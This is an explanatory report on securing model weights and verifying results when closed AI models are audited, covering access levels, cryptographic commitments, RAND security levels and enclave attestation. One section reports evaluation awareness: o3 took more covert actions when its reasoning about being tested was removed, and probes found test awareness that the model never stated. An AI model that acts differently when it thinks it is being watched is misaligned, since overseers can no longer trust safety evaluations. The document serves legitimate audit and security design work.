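# Protecting Model Weights and Verifying Evaluation Results in AI Audits

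## What an audit of a closed AI model must protect and prove

An AI audit is a structured evaluation that looks for risks in an AI system and checks whether the system meets a stated standard. Many of the most capable systems are closed, meaning that the company that trained the model lets people use it through a website or a programming interface (an API) but keeps the weights to itself. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable code can run the model without the company's permission. An outside auditor therefore has to test a closed model whose owner won't hand it over, and then give people who were not present some reason to believe the result.

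MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, has a safety benchmark called AILuminate. It keeps a reserve of AILuminate prompts that no model has ever processed, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Google DeepMind keeps the weights of its Gemini models secret. If MLCommons sends its prompts through Google's API, Google receives them in plain text, and they could end up in the next Gemini's training data, by design or by accident. If Google instead sends the weights to MLCommons, it has to trust that nobody there will leak or misuse them.

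Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe this bind in *Double Blind Evals* and give some evidence that the evaluator's worry is justified. They cite a study that found strong signs of benchmark leakage in the training of roughly half of 31 models. If a model has trained on the questions, its score partly measures memory. They also know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator a plain copy of frontier weights just to keep a benchmark secret. Contracts and promises not to log the prompts help, but they depend on trust, and even an honest company can accidentally include a benchmark file in a training run.

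Whichever side hands over its model or test prompts bears the risk, because a recipient can copy information and use it however they like. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) call this the copy problem in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. A possible solution is for neither side to hand anything to the other. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a pilot that ran MLCommons prompts on a Gemini model inside an enclave, a hardware-protected environment that keeps data encrypted in memory.

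### The parties, and how far inside the model they can see

Four parties matter in an audit of a closed AI model. The developer owns the model, the evaluator tests it, the host operates the machines the test runs on, and the reader is anyone who relies on the report, such as a regulator or a customer. One organisation can hold several of these roles. In the Gemini pilot, Google was both developer and host because the test ran on Google Cloud.

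The host is easy to overlook, but Trask, Messing and colleagues point out that it can in theory see all the data on its computers, and that it can also run a different program from the one the customer requested and send back false results. The reader of the audit is in the weakest position, having seen none of the model, the test or the machine.

How much the evaluator sees depends on the access the developer grants. Access is usually described in three levels, using terms that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adopted from software testing. In the table, activations are the values a model computes internally while it processes an input, gradients measure how sensitive its output is to small changes in the input or the weights, and fine-tuning is further training.

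| Access | What the evaluator gets | What becomes possible | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Test sets, hand-written attacks | Least of the three |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probability of each next word or some activations | More precise estimates of ability, attacks guided by probabilities | Details of the architecture |
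| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients, fine-tuning | Gradient-based attacks, study of internal representations | In the worst case, the weights |

Papers draw the line between grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning among the white-box methods. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box and reserves white-box for fine-tuning with a custom training objective. A report that says only "grey-box" therefore leaves unclear whether the evaluator could fine-tune the model.

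Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box access," which lets evaluators run any process on the weights but not copy them. This is probably the most useful idea in the scheme for a closed model, because auditors can use the weights without possessing them. An API built for research could provide this access. They also discuss giving auditors unrestricted white-box access in a secure room at the developer's offices, relying on supervision to keep the weights from leaving.

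Current practice falls well short of this. Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that developers often give outside evaluators only black-box access and days rather than weeks to work. Two outside teams had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Why some safety questions need more than outputs

Casper and colleagues start from the fact that one prompt can prove a model has a failure, while a thousand prompts that cause no misbehavior are only weak evidence that it has none, because they cover a tiny part of the possible inputs. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a failure is absent.

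Their example is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to pander to the views of its user. Say an auditor wants to know whether a model answers differently once a user mentions being conservative or liberal. With black-box access the auditor can collect examples and compare them. With white-box access the auditor can train a classifier on the model's internal representations, and see whether it can tell the two sorts of user apart. If it can't, the model seems to carry no information on which to pander, and this is stronger evidence than any pile of examples. (It is not proof. The classifier might just be a poor one, and Casper and colleagues grant that such methods are imperfect.)

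Another argument for giving auditors more than query access is that safety training can hide a model's dangerous abilities without removing them. Several experiments have undone this training by fine-tuning models on a small number of harmful examples. Auditors who can only query a model see it refuse, but if they are allowed to fine-tune it, they can look for the abilities that remain.

mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a professional algorithm auditor, disagrees with the paper and treats it as an example of what happens when academics write about work done mostly outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more measured. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and lists some advantages: it works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and produces results that reflect how the system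 behaves in practice.

Much of this disagreement goes away once auditors specify what they want to find out. Testing outputs is the natural way to study how a hiring tool treats applicants, because the outputs cause the harm. But a model would also produce clean outputs in testing if safety training had hidden a worrying ability, or if the worrying behaviour appeared only in deployment.

The argument is now about that bad case. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests frontier models for deception, concerns evaluation awareness. Models can distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in the two. Apollo and OpenAI tested this on OpenAI's o3 by editing the model's written reasoning. Removing the passages about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5%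 to 18.6%. Ordinary black-box access does not let an evaluator edit a model's reasoning.

Reading the reasoning may not be enough either, because a model may recognize a test without saying so. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview, the rate of stated awareness of being tested was 0.8%, but probes of the model's internal activations put the rate of unstated awareness at 6.5%. Apollo therefore asks for access to intermediate activations, as well as to the raw reasoning, fine-tuning and versions of the model with fewer safeguards.

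Apollo does this sort of testing for the leading developers, so it has an interest here, and its advice that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and always matters is stronger than a rate of 6.5% supports. The o3 experiment is harder to dismiss. Removing a few sentences of reasoning nearly doubled the model's rate of misbehaviour, which makes that rate a poor basis for a safety claim.

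Deeper access puts more of the developer's secrets at risk, though. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator who sees the probabilities of output words may be able to work out the model's size and architecture, and one who sees activations and gradients might recover some of its parameters. Developers therefore have the most reason to refuse the most informative audits, so protecting weights matters even to people who care only about the quality of the tests.

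### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Three tools from cryptography turn up in nearly every proposal for auditing closed models.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello", with a capital, into one that begins 185f8db3. Changing one number among the billions in a file of model weights also produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to reconstruct an unknown file of any complexity from its hash. A published hash can therefore identify a secret file without revealing its contents. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, suggest checking a model's hash or signature before an evaluation begins, so that nobody can substitute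 a simpler or sanitised version.

A digital signature ties a statement to the holder of a key. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which everyone can see. Suppose an evaluator signs the sentence "the model with hash 2cf24dba... scored 51%". If somebody later changes 51 to 61, anyone with the public key can see that the signature no longer matches the sentence. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved the sentence, but it doesn't show that the sentence is true, and anyone who steals the key can sign false statements with it.

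A commitment fixes a secret now so that its owner can't change it later. Suppose an evaluator decides that a model fails if it gives harmful answers to more than 4% of prompts, and doesn't want the developer to know the threshold before the test. Publishing the hash of "4" would be useless, because there are only 101 whole percentages and the developer could hash them all and look for the match. So the evaluator picks a long random number r, joins it to the secret s, and publishes

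c = H(r ‖ s),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". After the test the evaluator reveals r and s, and anyone can recompute c. The random number hides the threshold beforehand, and the hash stops the evaluator from swapping 4 for 6 once the results are in. The same trick works for a whole test set, with one cost: anyone who wants to check the commitment in this simple way has to see the prompts.

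### Two requirements that are easy to confuse

The developer needs weight custody, which means control over who can use or copy the weights. A full account of custody covers where each copy is, who can decrypt or run it and under what conditions, and when it will be destroyed. The reader needs verifiable reporting, which means that a person who was not present can establish which model the evaluator tested, with what test and software, and with what result. The evaluator's wish to keep the prompts secret is a confidentiality demand, like custody. When the developer and the evaluator both make such demands, the result is the mutual secrecy problem of the MLCommons case.

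An audit can have excellent custody of the weights and still produce a result that no one can verify. Suppose a developer invites an evaluator to test a model on an isolated computer in a guarded room. The weights never leave the building, and the evaluator reports that the model gave harmful answers to 2% of the prompts. But the developer could have loaded a more cautious version of the model that morning, and neither the evaluator nor the reader of the report would know. The physical security gives the reader no evidence of which model was tested, so the reader has to rely on the reputations of the two organisations.

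An audit can also prove its result when there are no secret weights to protect. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports running Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta lets people download, inside an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The model correctly answered 51.4% of 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In the paper's design, the enclave issues a signed statement that binds the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to the result, so a reader who trusts Amazon's hardware can check what produced the score.

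The experiment by Schnabl and colleagues also shows why a reader needs the model's hash as well as its name. They had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, storing each weight in fewer bits. The uncompressed version, run on an ordinary graphics processor, scored 58.9%. They attribute the difference between the two versions' scores to numerical precision and to how much text the model could take in at once. Both versions are called "Llama 3.1", so a developer who wanted its model to look safer or less capable than it is would have some room to choose between them.

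The requirements can also conflict. Publishing complete transcripts of a test would do a lot to convince readers, but it would make the secret prompts unusable in future tests and might reveal something about the model.

Still, protecting the weights and proving the result rely on many of the same tools. The developer can use a hash to identify the file it is releasing, and the reader can use the same hash to identify the file the evaluator tested. Both also need to know what software is running on the machine. Trask, Messing and colleagues give the example of a computer that still accepts remote logins, where an administrator could log in and change the software after everyone had checked it. The administrator could then copy the weights or alter the score.

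Both guarantees also depend on keys. One key decrypts the weights and another signs the report, and if either is stolen, the corresponding guarantee fails. Somebody must also keep honest records. Custody records show who used the weights and when. Records for the report should show every run, not only the published one, because a perfectly verifiable report on a selected result can still mislead people. According to a study that Trask, Messing and colleagues cite, one leading developer tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published the top scorer.

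### Structured transparency

The general idea predates the current concern with AI audits. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues named it "structured transparency" in 2020, at the suggestion of the researcher Eric Drexler. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with the knowledge. Their oldest example is the secret ballot, which lets everybody learn the count without learning how a neighbour voted. Another is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can clear a bag without revealing what else is inside.

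They split the problem into five parts and explain them with the example of a letter. Each part has a counterpart in an audit, though some rows match more loosely than others.

| Part | In a letter | In an audit of a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope | The host and the other party cannot read the weights or the prompts |
| Output privacy | Leaving private matters out of the text | Nobody can reconstruct the weights or the prompts from the results |
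| Input verification | The signature | The model and the test are the ones the parties named |
| Output verification | The wax seal | The score really came from running that test on that model |
| Flow governance | A safe with a combination lock | No party can change the rules alone |

Custody draws mostly on the privacy rows and verifiable reporting mostly on the verification rows, while flow governance serves both. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues wrote that privacy and verification are in tension, and hoped that new cryptographic tools would reduce the conflict. With paper documents, an inspector usually has to see everything to confirm anything, and someone then has to oversee the inspector.

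*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applied the five parts to AI governance, and in 2025 Tlaie and Farrell applied them to outside evaluations of general-purpose models. They judged enclaves the most promising way to keep inputs private, but did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. That same year, Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of an eight-billion-parameter model in an enclave, though it ran slowly.

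## Deciding how strongly to protect the weights and where to run the evaluation

In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers access to LLaMA, then one of the leading language models. Someone posted the complete model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) attributes the leak to human and technical errors, made worse by weak protections. A developer can't recall its weights once strangers have downloaded them, so it needs to protect them before it lends the model to an auditor.

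Someone who steals a model's weights avoids paying for training, the most expensive part of building it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

### The custody inventory

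Before deciding where to run an audit, a developer needs to know what it has to protect. A custody inventory lists every copy of the weights, every key that opens one, every person and program allowed to use the weights, the logs of that use, and the evidence that retired copies are gone.

Copies of the weights are easy to undercount. Besides the version that serves customers, there are backups, earlier checkpoints, fine-tuned variants and compressed versions, such as the one Schnabl and colleagues made to fit Llama into an enclave. A thief needs only the least protected copy, and RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" as a separate attack route. RAND also treats moving all copies onto a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls.

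For each encryption key, the inventory should record who holds it and which copies it opens, because the theft of a key that opens every copy would expose them all. RAND recommends using a key management system to store keys and control their use.

The list of authorised users should include software accounts as well as people. Most people who work with a model never need to read the whole weights file, so RAND suggests that they use an interface that makes copying difficult, and that several people approve any sensitive access. Evaluators join the list when an audit begins, and someone has to remove them afterwards. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts that are disabled automatically.

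The logs are of little use if an administrator who could copy the weights could also edit the logs. This is presumably why RAND's stricter benchmarks protect logs in hardware.

Deletion is the weakest entry in the list. Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require evaluators to destroy data, but a certificate of destruction only covers the disks that someone remembered to wipe. A better method is to keep the weights encrypted at all times and then destroy the only key, which makes any forgotten copy useless. This works only if the evaluator never held the weights unencrypted. Otherwise, the developer has to trust the evaluator that no other copy exists, which is a good reason not to hand over an unencrypted copy.

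Some secrets can't be inventoried. A model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize. In a later report on the techniques behind AI progress, RAND found such know-how much harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar problem for audits, where an evaluator that works for several developers may carry what it learned at one to the next.

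### Five levels of security, defined by the attacker

Calling model weights "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. To do this for its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights. The vectors fall into nine categories and range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, side channels (reading secrets from clues such as a machine's emissions), armed break-ins and military takeover.

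RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and scored each class from 1 to 5 on each vector. The score is the likelihood that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection. For example, amateurs have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a company's machine-learning software, while the most capable states have more than an 80% chance. In general, a defence belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack it prevents, though RAND adjusted the lists after consulting its experts further.

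| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, an access log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who try their luck | Weights only on servers, keys in a management system, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces, approval by several people, frequent integrity checks |
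| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output rate, confidential computing when available |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection beyond SL4, such as purpose-built data centres |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for audits because SL2 does not address insider threats at all, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. For security purposes, an evaluator with deep access to a model is an insider, so SL3 looks like the minimum for a white-box audit.

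Each score covers a single attempt, but a valuable model will attract many. If five groups each have a 20% chance and act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The experts also agreed much more about ordinary hacking than about physical attacks, supply-chain attacks and spies, and they disagreed especially about side channels. Some of these attacks threaten enclaves, so the estimates are least reliable for some of the risks that matter most to anyone relying on an enclave.

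In August 2026 RAND published a detailed specification for the middle level, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*. It contains 262 controls, adapted from a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, against 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. The 2024 report listed 38 vectors, of which RAND judged eight feasible only for state-level attackers, so one would expect about 30 here. RAND estimates that a company could implement the controls step by step in six to 12 months.

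The 2024 benchmark's examples of SL3 measures include dedicated devices for weights, routine sweeps of the premises for unauthorised equipment, a cap on how many queries one set of credentials can make, and decoy systems that reveal an intruder. A separate RAND tool provides a checklist of storage controls, such as keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices, and isolating that storage from outside access. Some of these measures are cheap, but sweeping the premises and screening staff are not, and an evaluator with a dozen employees would struggle to do what a developer with thousands can.

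*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) says only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" attackers with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities for running trained models at SL5, with data diodes (one-way data links). RAND thinks companies could build them now with proven technology, but the facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. A fixed benchmark could probably run in such a facility, but an evaluator who revises the test daily in response to results would find it close to unusable.

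### Where developers stand now

There is little public evidence about how secure developers are. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

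Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes her and describes Anthropic's August risk report. In the report, Anthropic acknowledged that its measures were not enough against sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the required level. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses, so this admission is probably better evidence than the anonymous sources, though it falls far short of an independent assessment.

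If the reports are right, a developer that serves customers from data centres at around SL3 would gain little from holding its audits at SL5, because a capable thief would steal the production copy instead. The developer also couldn't reasonably reject an evaluator for falling short of SL5, though it could object to a site less secure than its own or to having another copy to defend. The sensible goal is for the audit to add as little as possible to the developer's existing risk.

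Confidential computing may be an exception to working through the levels in order. The 2024 benchmarks introduce it at SL4, but when RAND (2024) announced that report, it listed confidential computing among a few measures that developers should prioritise immediately. None of these measures was widely used then, but RAND thought all of them were feasible within a year.

### How an evaluator's access adds to the risk

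RAND was thinking mainly about thieves. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, looked at the people a developer lets in on purpose. They identify seven risks:

- model theft, including distillation, which means training an imitation on the model's outputs
- capability reconstruction, or learning enough about how the developer built the model to make a similar one
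- model manipulation, such as planting a backdoor
- safety bypass, often called jailbreaking
- accidental exposure
- credential compromise, where an attacker steals an evaluator's login
- access persistence, where access outlives the audit

An eighth heading, weaponisation, covers what an attacker might do with the model afterwards.

They then rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. Their summary counts six types of access, but the matrix itself has eight rows. It rates these combinations as high:

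| What the evaluator can reach | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Safety bypass |
| Model internals, read only | Model theft, accidental exposure |
| Model internals, with power to change them | Model manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, access persistence |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | None |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
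| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and connected systems | Access persistence |
| Computing infrastructure | Credential compromise, access persistence |

A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that type of access, not that the attack would do more harm. Queries rate high for safety bypass because people jailbreak a model by talking to it, and finding jailbreaks is often the evaluator's task. The theft column matters most for the custody of weights. Only read access to the internals rates high in that column, while queries, write access and access to the infrastructure all rate medium.

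The ratings are based on expert judgement. Hurel and colleagues held three online workshops between October and December 2025 with 39 experts, some of them from AI developers, and participants and other specialists reviewed drafts. Google supported the project, but the conclusions don't favour a developer that might want outside access to look dangerous, since Hurel and colleagues oppose blanket restrictions and want protections that fit each evaluation. A bigger weakness is the shortage of incidents. Most of their examples, such as stolen login tokens for a sales chatbot, happened outside AI evaluations. They call the ratings indicative and expect to revise them.

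The matrix also leaves out threats from the developer, such as reading the evaluator's secret prompts or quietly substituting a better-behaved model. Anyone who chose a site from this matrix alone would tend to pick the one the developer controls most tightly.

### Five places to run the test

The table below adds those two missing concerns to the risk of theft. It assumes that each party follows the arrangement but might abuse any power the arrangement gives it.

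| Arrangement | Who could copy the weights | Who could see the tests | Who could falsify the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | The developer's own staff; the evaluator could only imitate the model or recover small parts of it | The developer | The developer, by answering with another model; the evaluator, by misreporting |
| Room at the developer's premises | The developer's staff; the evaluator, if supervision fails | The developer, if it controls the machines | The developer, by loading another model; the evaluator, by misreporting |
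| Evaluator's machines | The evaluator's staff and anyone who breaks in | The evaluator only | The evaluator; the developer, by sending another model |
| Neutral facility | The facility's operator and anyone who breaks in | The operator | The operator; the developer, by sending another model |
| Enclave | Someone who defeats the hardware, or who gets leaky code approved | The same | Someone who defeats the hardware or steals a signing key |

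If one of the parties rents its machines from a cloud company, that company belongs in the first two columns of every row except the enclave row, and it could also tamper with the result.

APIs are popular because they already exist and create no new copy of the weights. They can also offer more than plain queries, including some of the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues describe. But the evaluator sees only what the developer's servers send back.

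A room at the developer's premises lets evaluators do much deeper work. Other industries already have procedures for this, and Charnock and colleagues mention escorts, staff screening, document rooms and bans on wireless connections for visitors' devices. However, the evaluator may not be able to verify which model it is testing. It can ask for the model's hash, but if the developer's computer calculates the hash, that computer can display whatever the evaluator expects.

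If the test runs on the evaluator's machines, the prompts stay private and the evaluator can itself hash the weights file, but the developer has to rely on the evaluator's security. LLaMA's weights leaked after Meta shared them with outside researchers. An evaluator that tests models from four developers would also hold four sets of weights, making it a more attractive target than any one of its clients.

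A neutral facility, such as one run by a university or public laboratory, suits parties who distrust each other but can agree on a third party. It would have to meet the security level of every developer that used it. The parties would also still have to trust the operator, who could read or alter anything.

An enclave is the only one of the five options that doesn't require trusting whoever runs the machines, as long as the hardware's security isn't broken. The developer releases the decryption key only after the enclave has proved what software it loaded, and the two sides agree beforehand on what information may leave the enclave. The developer could still supply a model that differs from the one it sells. If the report includes the model's hash, the developer can't later pass off a different file as the one evaluated.

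An enclave still has to sit in somebody's building, so someone has to choose a host. Hardware attacks are easier for a person who can open the machine, and each possible host has different reasons to try one. A developer already has the weights but could break in to get the secret prompts or a better score, while an evaluator already has the prompts but could break in to get the weights. A neutral host has less reason to attack, so putting an enclave in a neutral facility is probably the strongest combination in theory, though it also takes the most work to arrange.

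The time available may determine the choice before any of these other factors do. Outside evaluators often get only days, although some assessments run past 20 business days, and a five-day audit leaves little time to set up an enclave. Charnock and colleagues also note that enclaves need to become more efficient on large models and easier to operate, and that all parties still have to be online at the same time.

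### Three evaluations, three answers

The right place to run an evaluation depends on the test. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels that combine access to the model with information about it. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for cases such as step changes in ability or releases that depend on the evaluation's results.

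The first example is a refusal benchmark, a set of 2,000 harmful requests that a model should turn down. AL1 is enough because the evaluator needs only the answers. Two thousand queries are very few for training an imitation, so the weights are at little risk and the evaluator can use the developer's API, provided the prompts are public or the evaluator can accept the developer seeing them. If the prompts must stay secret, the enclave is the better choice, to protect the evaluator's prompts rather than the developer's weights. Sending the weights to the evaluator would make no sense, because the developer would take the largest risk for the least demanding test.

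Commercial systems often surround a model with separate filters that block some requests and answers. If the enclave holds only the model, the benchmark measures the model without its filters, a version that customers may never use. The parties have to decide whether to test the model alone or with its filters, and put the filters in the enclave if they are part of the test.

Suppose the evaluator wants to study internal activations, perhaps to find out whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Access to a few selected activations counts as grey-box and access to the full set as white-box, so the study falls under AL2 or AL3. Hurel and colleagues rate the theft risk from read access to the internals as high, although activations are not weights and the evaluator can study them without holding the weights.

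A limit on outgoing data strict enough to stop somebody copying the weights would also stop an evaluator from taking away the activations it records, because the activations can take up more space than the weights. At two bytes per number, a model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes. If the model has 80 layers that each produce 8,192 activations per token, the activations for one token take about 1.3 megabytes. A modest study of 1,000 prompts with 500 tokens each would then produce about 655 gigabytes, more than four times the size of the model.

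The analysis therefore has to run where the model is held, and only the findings can leave. A room on the developer's premises allows this, and so does an API if the developer is willing to run the evaluator's analysis code. An enclave also allows it and adds evidence of which model the evaluator examined. That evidence is worth some inconvenience if the finding will support a public safety claim. For exploratory work, where researchers often change what they look at, the room is probably better, and they can confirm the final result in an enclave afterwards.

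Fine-tuning a model to bring out abilities that its safety training may have hidden is the hardest of the three. Hurel and colleagues, who borrow the three access levels, place fine-tuning at AL2 and full write access at AL3. They rate write access as the riskiest type overall. It is risky because a successful test produces a working copy of the model with its safeguards removed. That copy needs its own entry in the custody inventory and is more dangerous to lose than the original.

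For this reason, the evaluator's own machines are the worst place for the test. Fine-tuning through an API is safer, and developers already offer it to customers. But the developer would see the training examples and could filter them or train the model less thoroughly than the evaluator asked. After poor fine-tuning, a model with hidden capabilities looks much like one without them, so the evaluator needs some way to confirm that the training really took place.

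An enclave could provide that, if it has enough memory. Ordinary fine-tuning of every weight takes roughly eight times as much memory as holding the weights, or more than a terabyte for the 70-billion-weight model. Methods that train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged need far less, so the evaluator could reasonably start with them. The enclave also helps with deletion, which is hard to prove elsewhere. Its memory is lost when it shuts down, so if the approved code never saves the altered model, no copy remains.

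## Setting up the enclave and releasing the weights to it

Encryption usually protects data stored on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor has to decrypt data to compute with it. On an ordinary server, the host could then read the weights and the prompts. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, prevents this because the processor encrypts the memory with a key that it doesn't share with the rest of the machine.

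### What an enclave keeps out

Cloud companies run their customers' software in virtual machines, with several on each computer, under a control program called a hypervisor. Normally the hypervisor can read and change everything in a virtual machine. AMD's SEV-SNP technology turns a whole virtual machine into an enclave, designed to protect it from the hypervisor. Intel's equivalent is TDX. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe the attacker AMD designed it to resist: a hypervisor that can write anywhere in the computer's memory, pause or copy the virtual machine, and control every device attached to it.

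Against that attacker, SEV-SNP is meant to keep the memory secret, detect tampering, and let the virtual machine prove to a remote party what software it started with. A hypervisor that can't read a page of encrypted memory could still tamper with it by saving a copy and restoring it later, undoing whatever the program wrote in the meantime. Encryption alone wouldn't prevent this, because the old page is still validly encrypted, so the hardware has to check for it separately.

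SEV-SNP does not guarantee that the program will run. Whoever controls the machine can switch it off, so a developer that hosts its own audit could interrupt a run and ask to start again. The audit's records should therefore include runs that never finished.

The trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for an enclave's guarantees to hold. For SEV-SNP, it includes AMD's chip and firmware, AMD's handling of its root keys, and all the software inside the virtual machine, including the operating system. It excludes the hypervisor, the cloud company's administrative tools and its other customers. Asad and colleagues point out that the company running the hypervisor usually also owns the building, so the design guards against the company's hypervisor while relying on the same company not to attack the chips physically. Researchers have shown that such physical attacks work.

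Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which Schnabl and colleagues used for their Llama test, rely on Amazon's hypervisor to isolate and attest the enclave. Everyone therefore has to trust Amazon, which also hosts the enclave. An outside security firm has reviewed Amazon's claim that its staff have no access, but most readers of an audit couldn't check the claim themselves.

### One launch, step by step

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), sets out a reference design for running a model while keeping its weights, its users' data or both secret. The paper is about serving customers and excludes fine-tuning and interpretability research, but its roles also fit an audit, with the evaluator supplying the data instead of the customer.

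Before the launch, the developer encrypts the weights with a data key, K. It then encrypts K with a master key that stays inside a key management system, also called a key broker. The launch then goes like this:

1. Load the software. The host starts a virtual machine from an image, a file containing the operating system and the program that will load and run the model. The image holds no secrets, so every party can inspect it. The encrypted weights can sit on ordinary storage, where the host can copy them but not read them.

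2. Measure each layer. The processor hashes the image's initial contents before running them. Software that loads later can extend the measurement, with each layer hashing the next before starting it: m′ = H(m ‖ H(L)), where m is the measurement so far and L is the next layer, with H and ‖ as in the formula for commitments. A change to any measured layer changes the final value.

3. Create a temporary key. The enclave generates a new pair of keys for this session. The private key never leaves the enclave's memory.

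4. Sign the attestation. The key broker sends a random number, the challenge. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement, the challenge and the temporary public key, using a signing key that traces back to secrets fused into the chip during manufacturing. Because the challenge is new, nobody can pass off a report recorded last month, before somebody tampered with the machine.

5. Check the report. The key broker follows a chain of certificates from the signature up to the chip's manufacturer, which establishes that the hardware is genuine. It then confirms the challenge and compares the measurement with the values the parties agreed on.

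6. Release the weight key. The key broker decrypts K, encrypts it again with the temporary public key, and sends it. An impostor who relayed the enclave's report would receive a key that only the enclave can open.

7. Run the model. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory, takes in the prompts and produces the agreed results.

8. Destroy the session. Shutting down the enclave erases the temporary private key and the decrypted weights. The developer also withdraws the enclave's permission to request K and deletes the encrypted file. The last part is easy to skip, but a thief who copied the file could keep it for years in the hope that somebody steals the key or breaks the cipher.

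The evaluator needs to verify its own attestation report before sending its prompts, rather than rely on the developer's check in step 5, because the developer has an interest in seeing the prompts. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a working prototype for chatting privately with a model in the cloud. The user's computer agrees on a temporary shared key with the enclave and then checks the attestation. An evaluator could protect its prompts in the same way.

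NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. This keeps it from slowing down the test, but the attestation report covers only the software as it was loaded. If someone exploits a flaw in the program two hours later, the report will look the same.

### Adding the GPU

Large models run on GPUs, which are separate from the main processor (the CPU), so the weights have to leave the CPU's protected memory to reach them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to handle this. One is to attach an ordinary GPU to the CPU's enclave and block everyone else from using it. They call this "not airtight" because the data travels to the GPU unencrypted. The other is to use a GPU with its own protection, such as NVIDIA's H100. The CPU enclave decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the GPU, and sends them to the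 GPU, which decrypts them.

The second design needs attestations from both the CPU and the GPU. Each of NVIDIA's current Blackwell GPUs signs a report about itself with a private key fused into the chip during manufacturing. An NVIDIA service checks this report and the CPU's measurements against a list of known good values.

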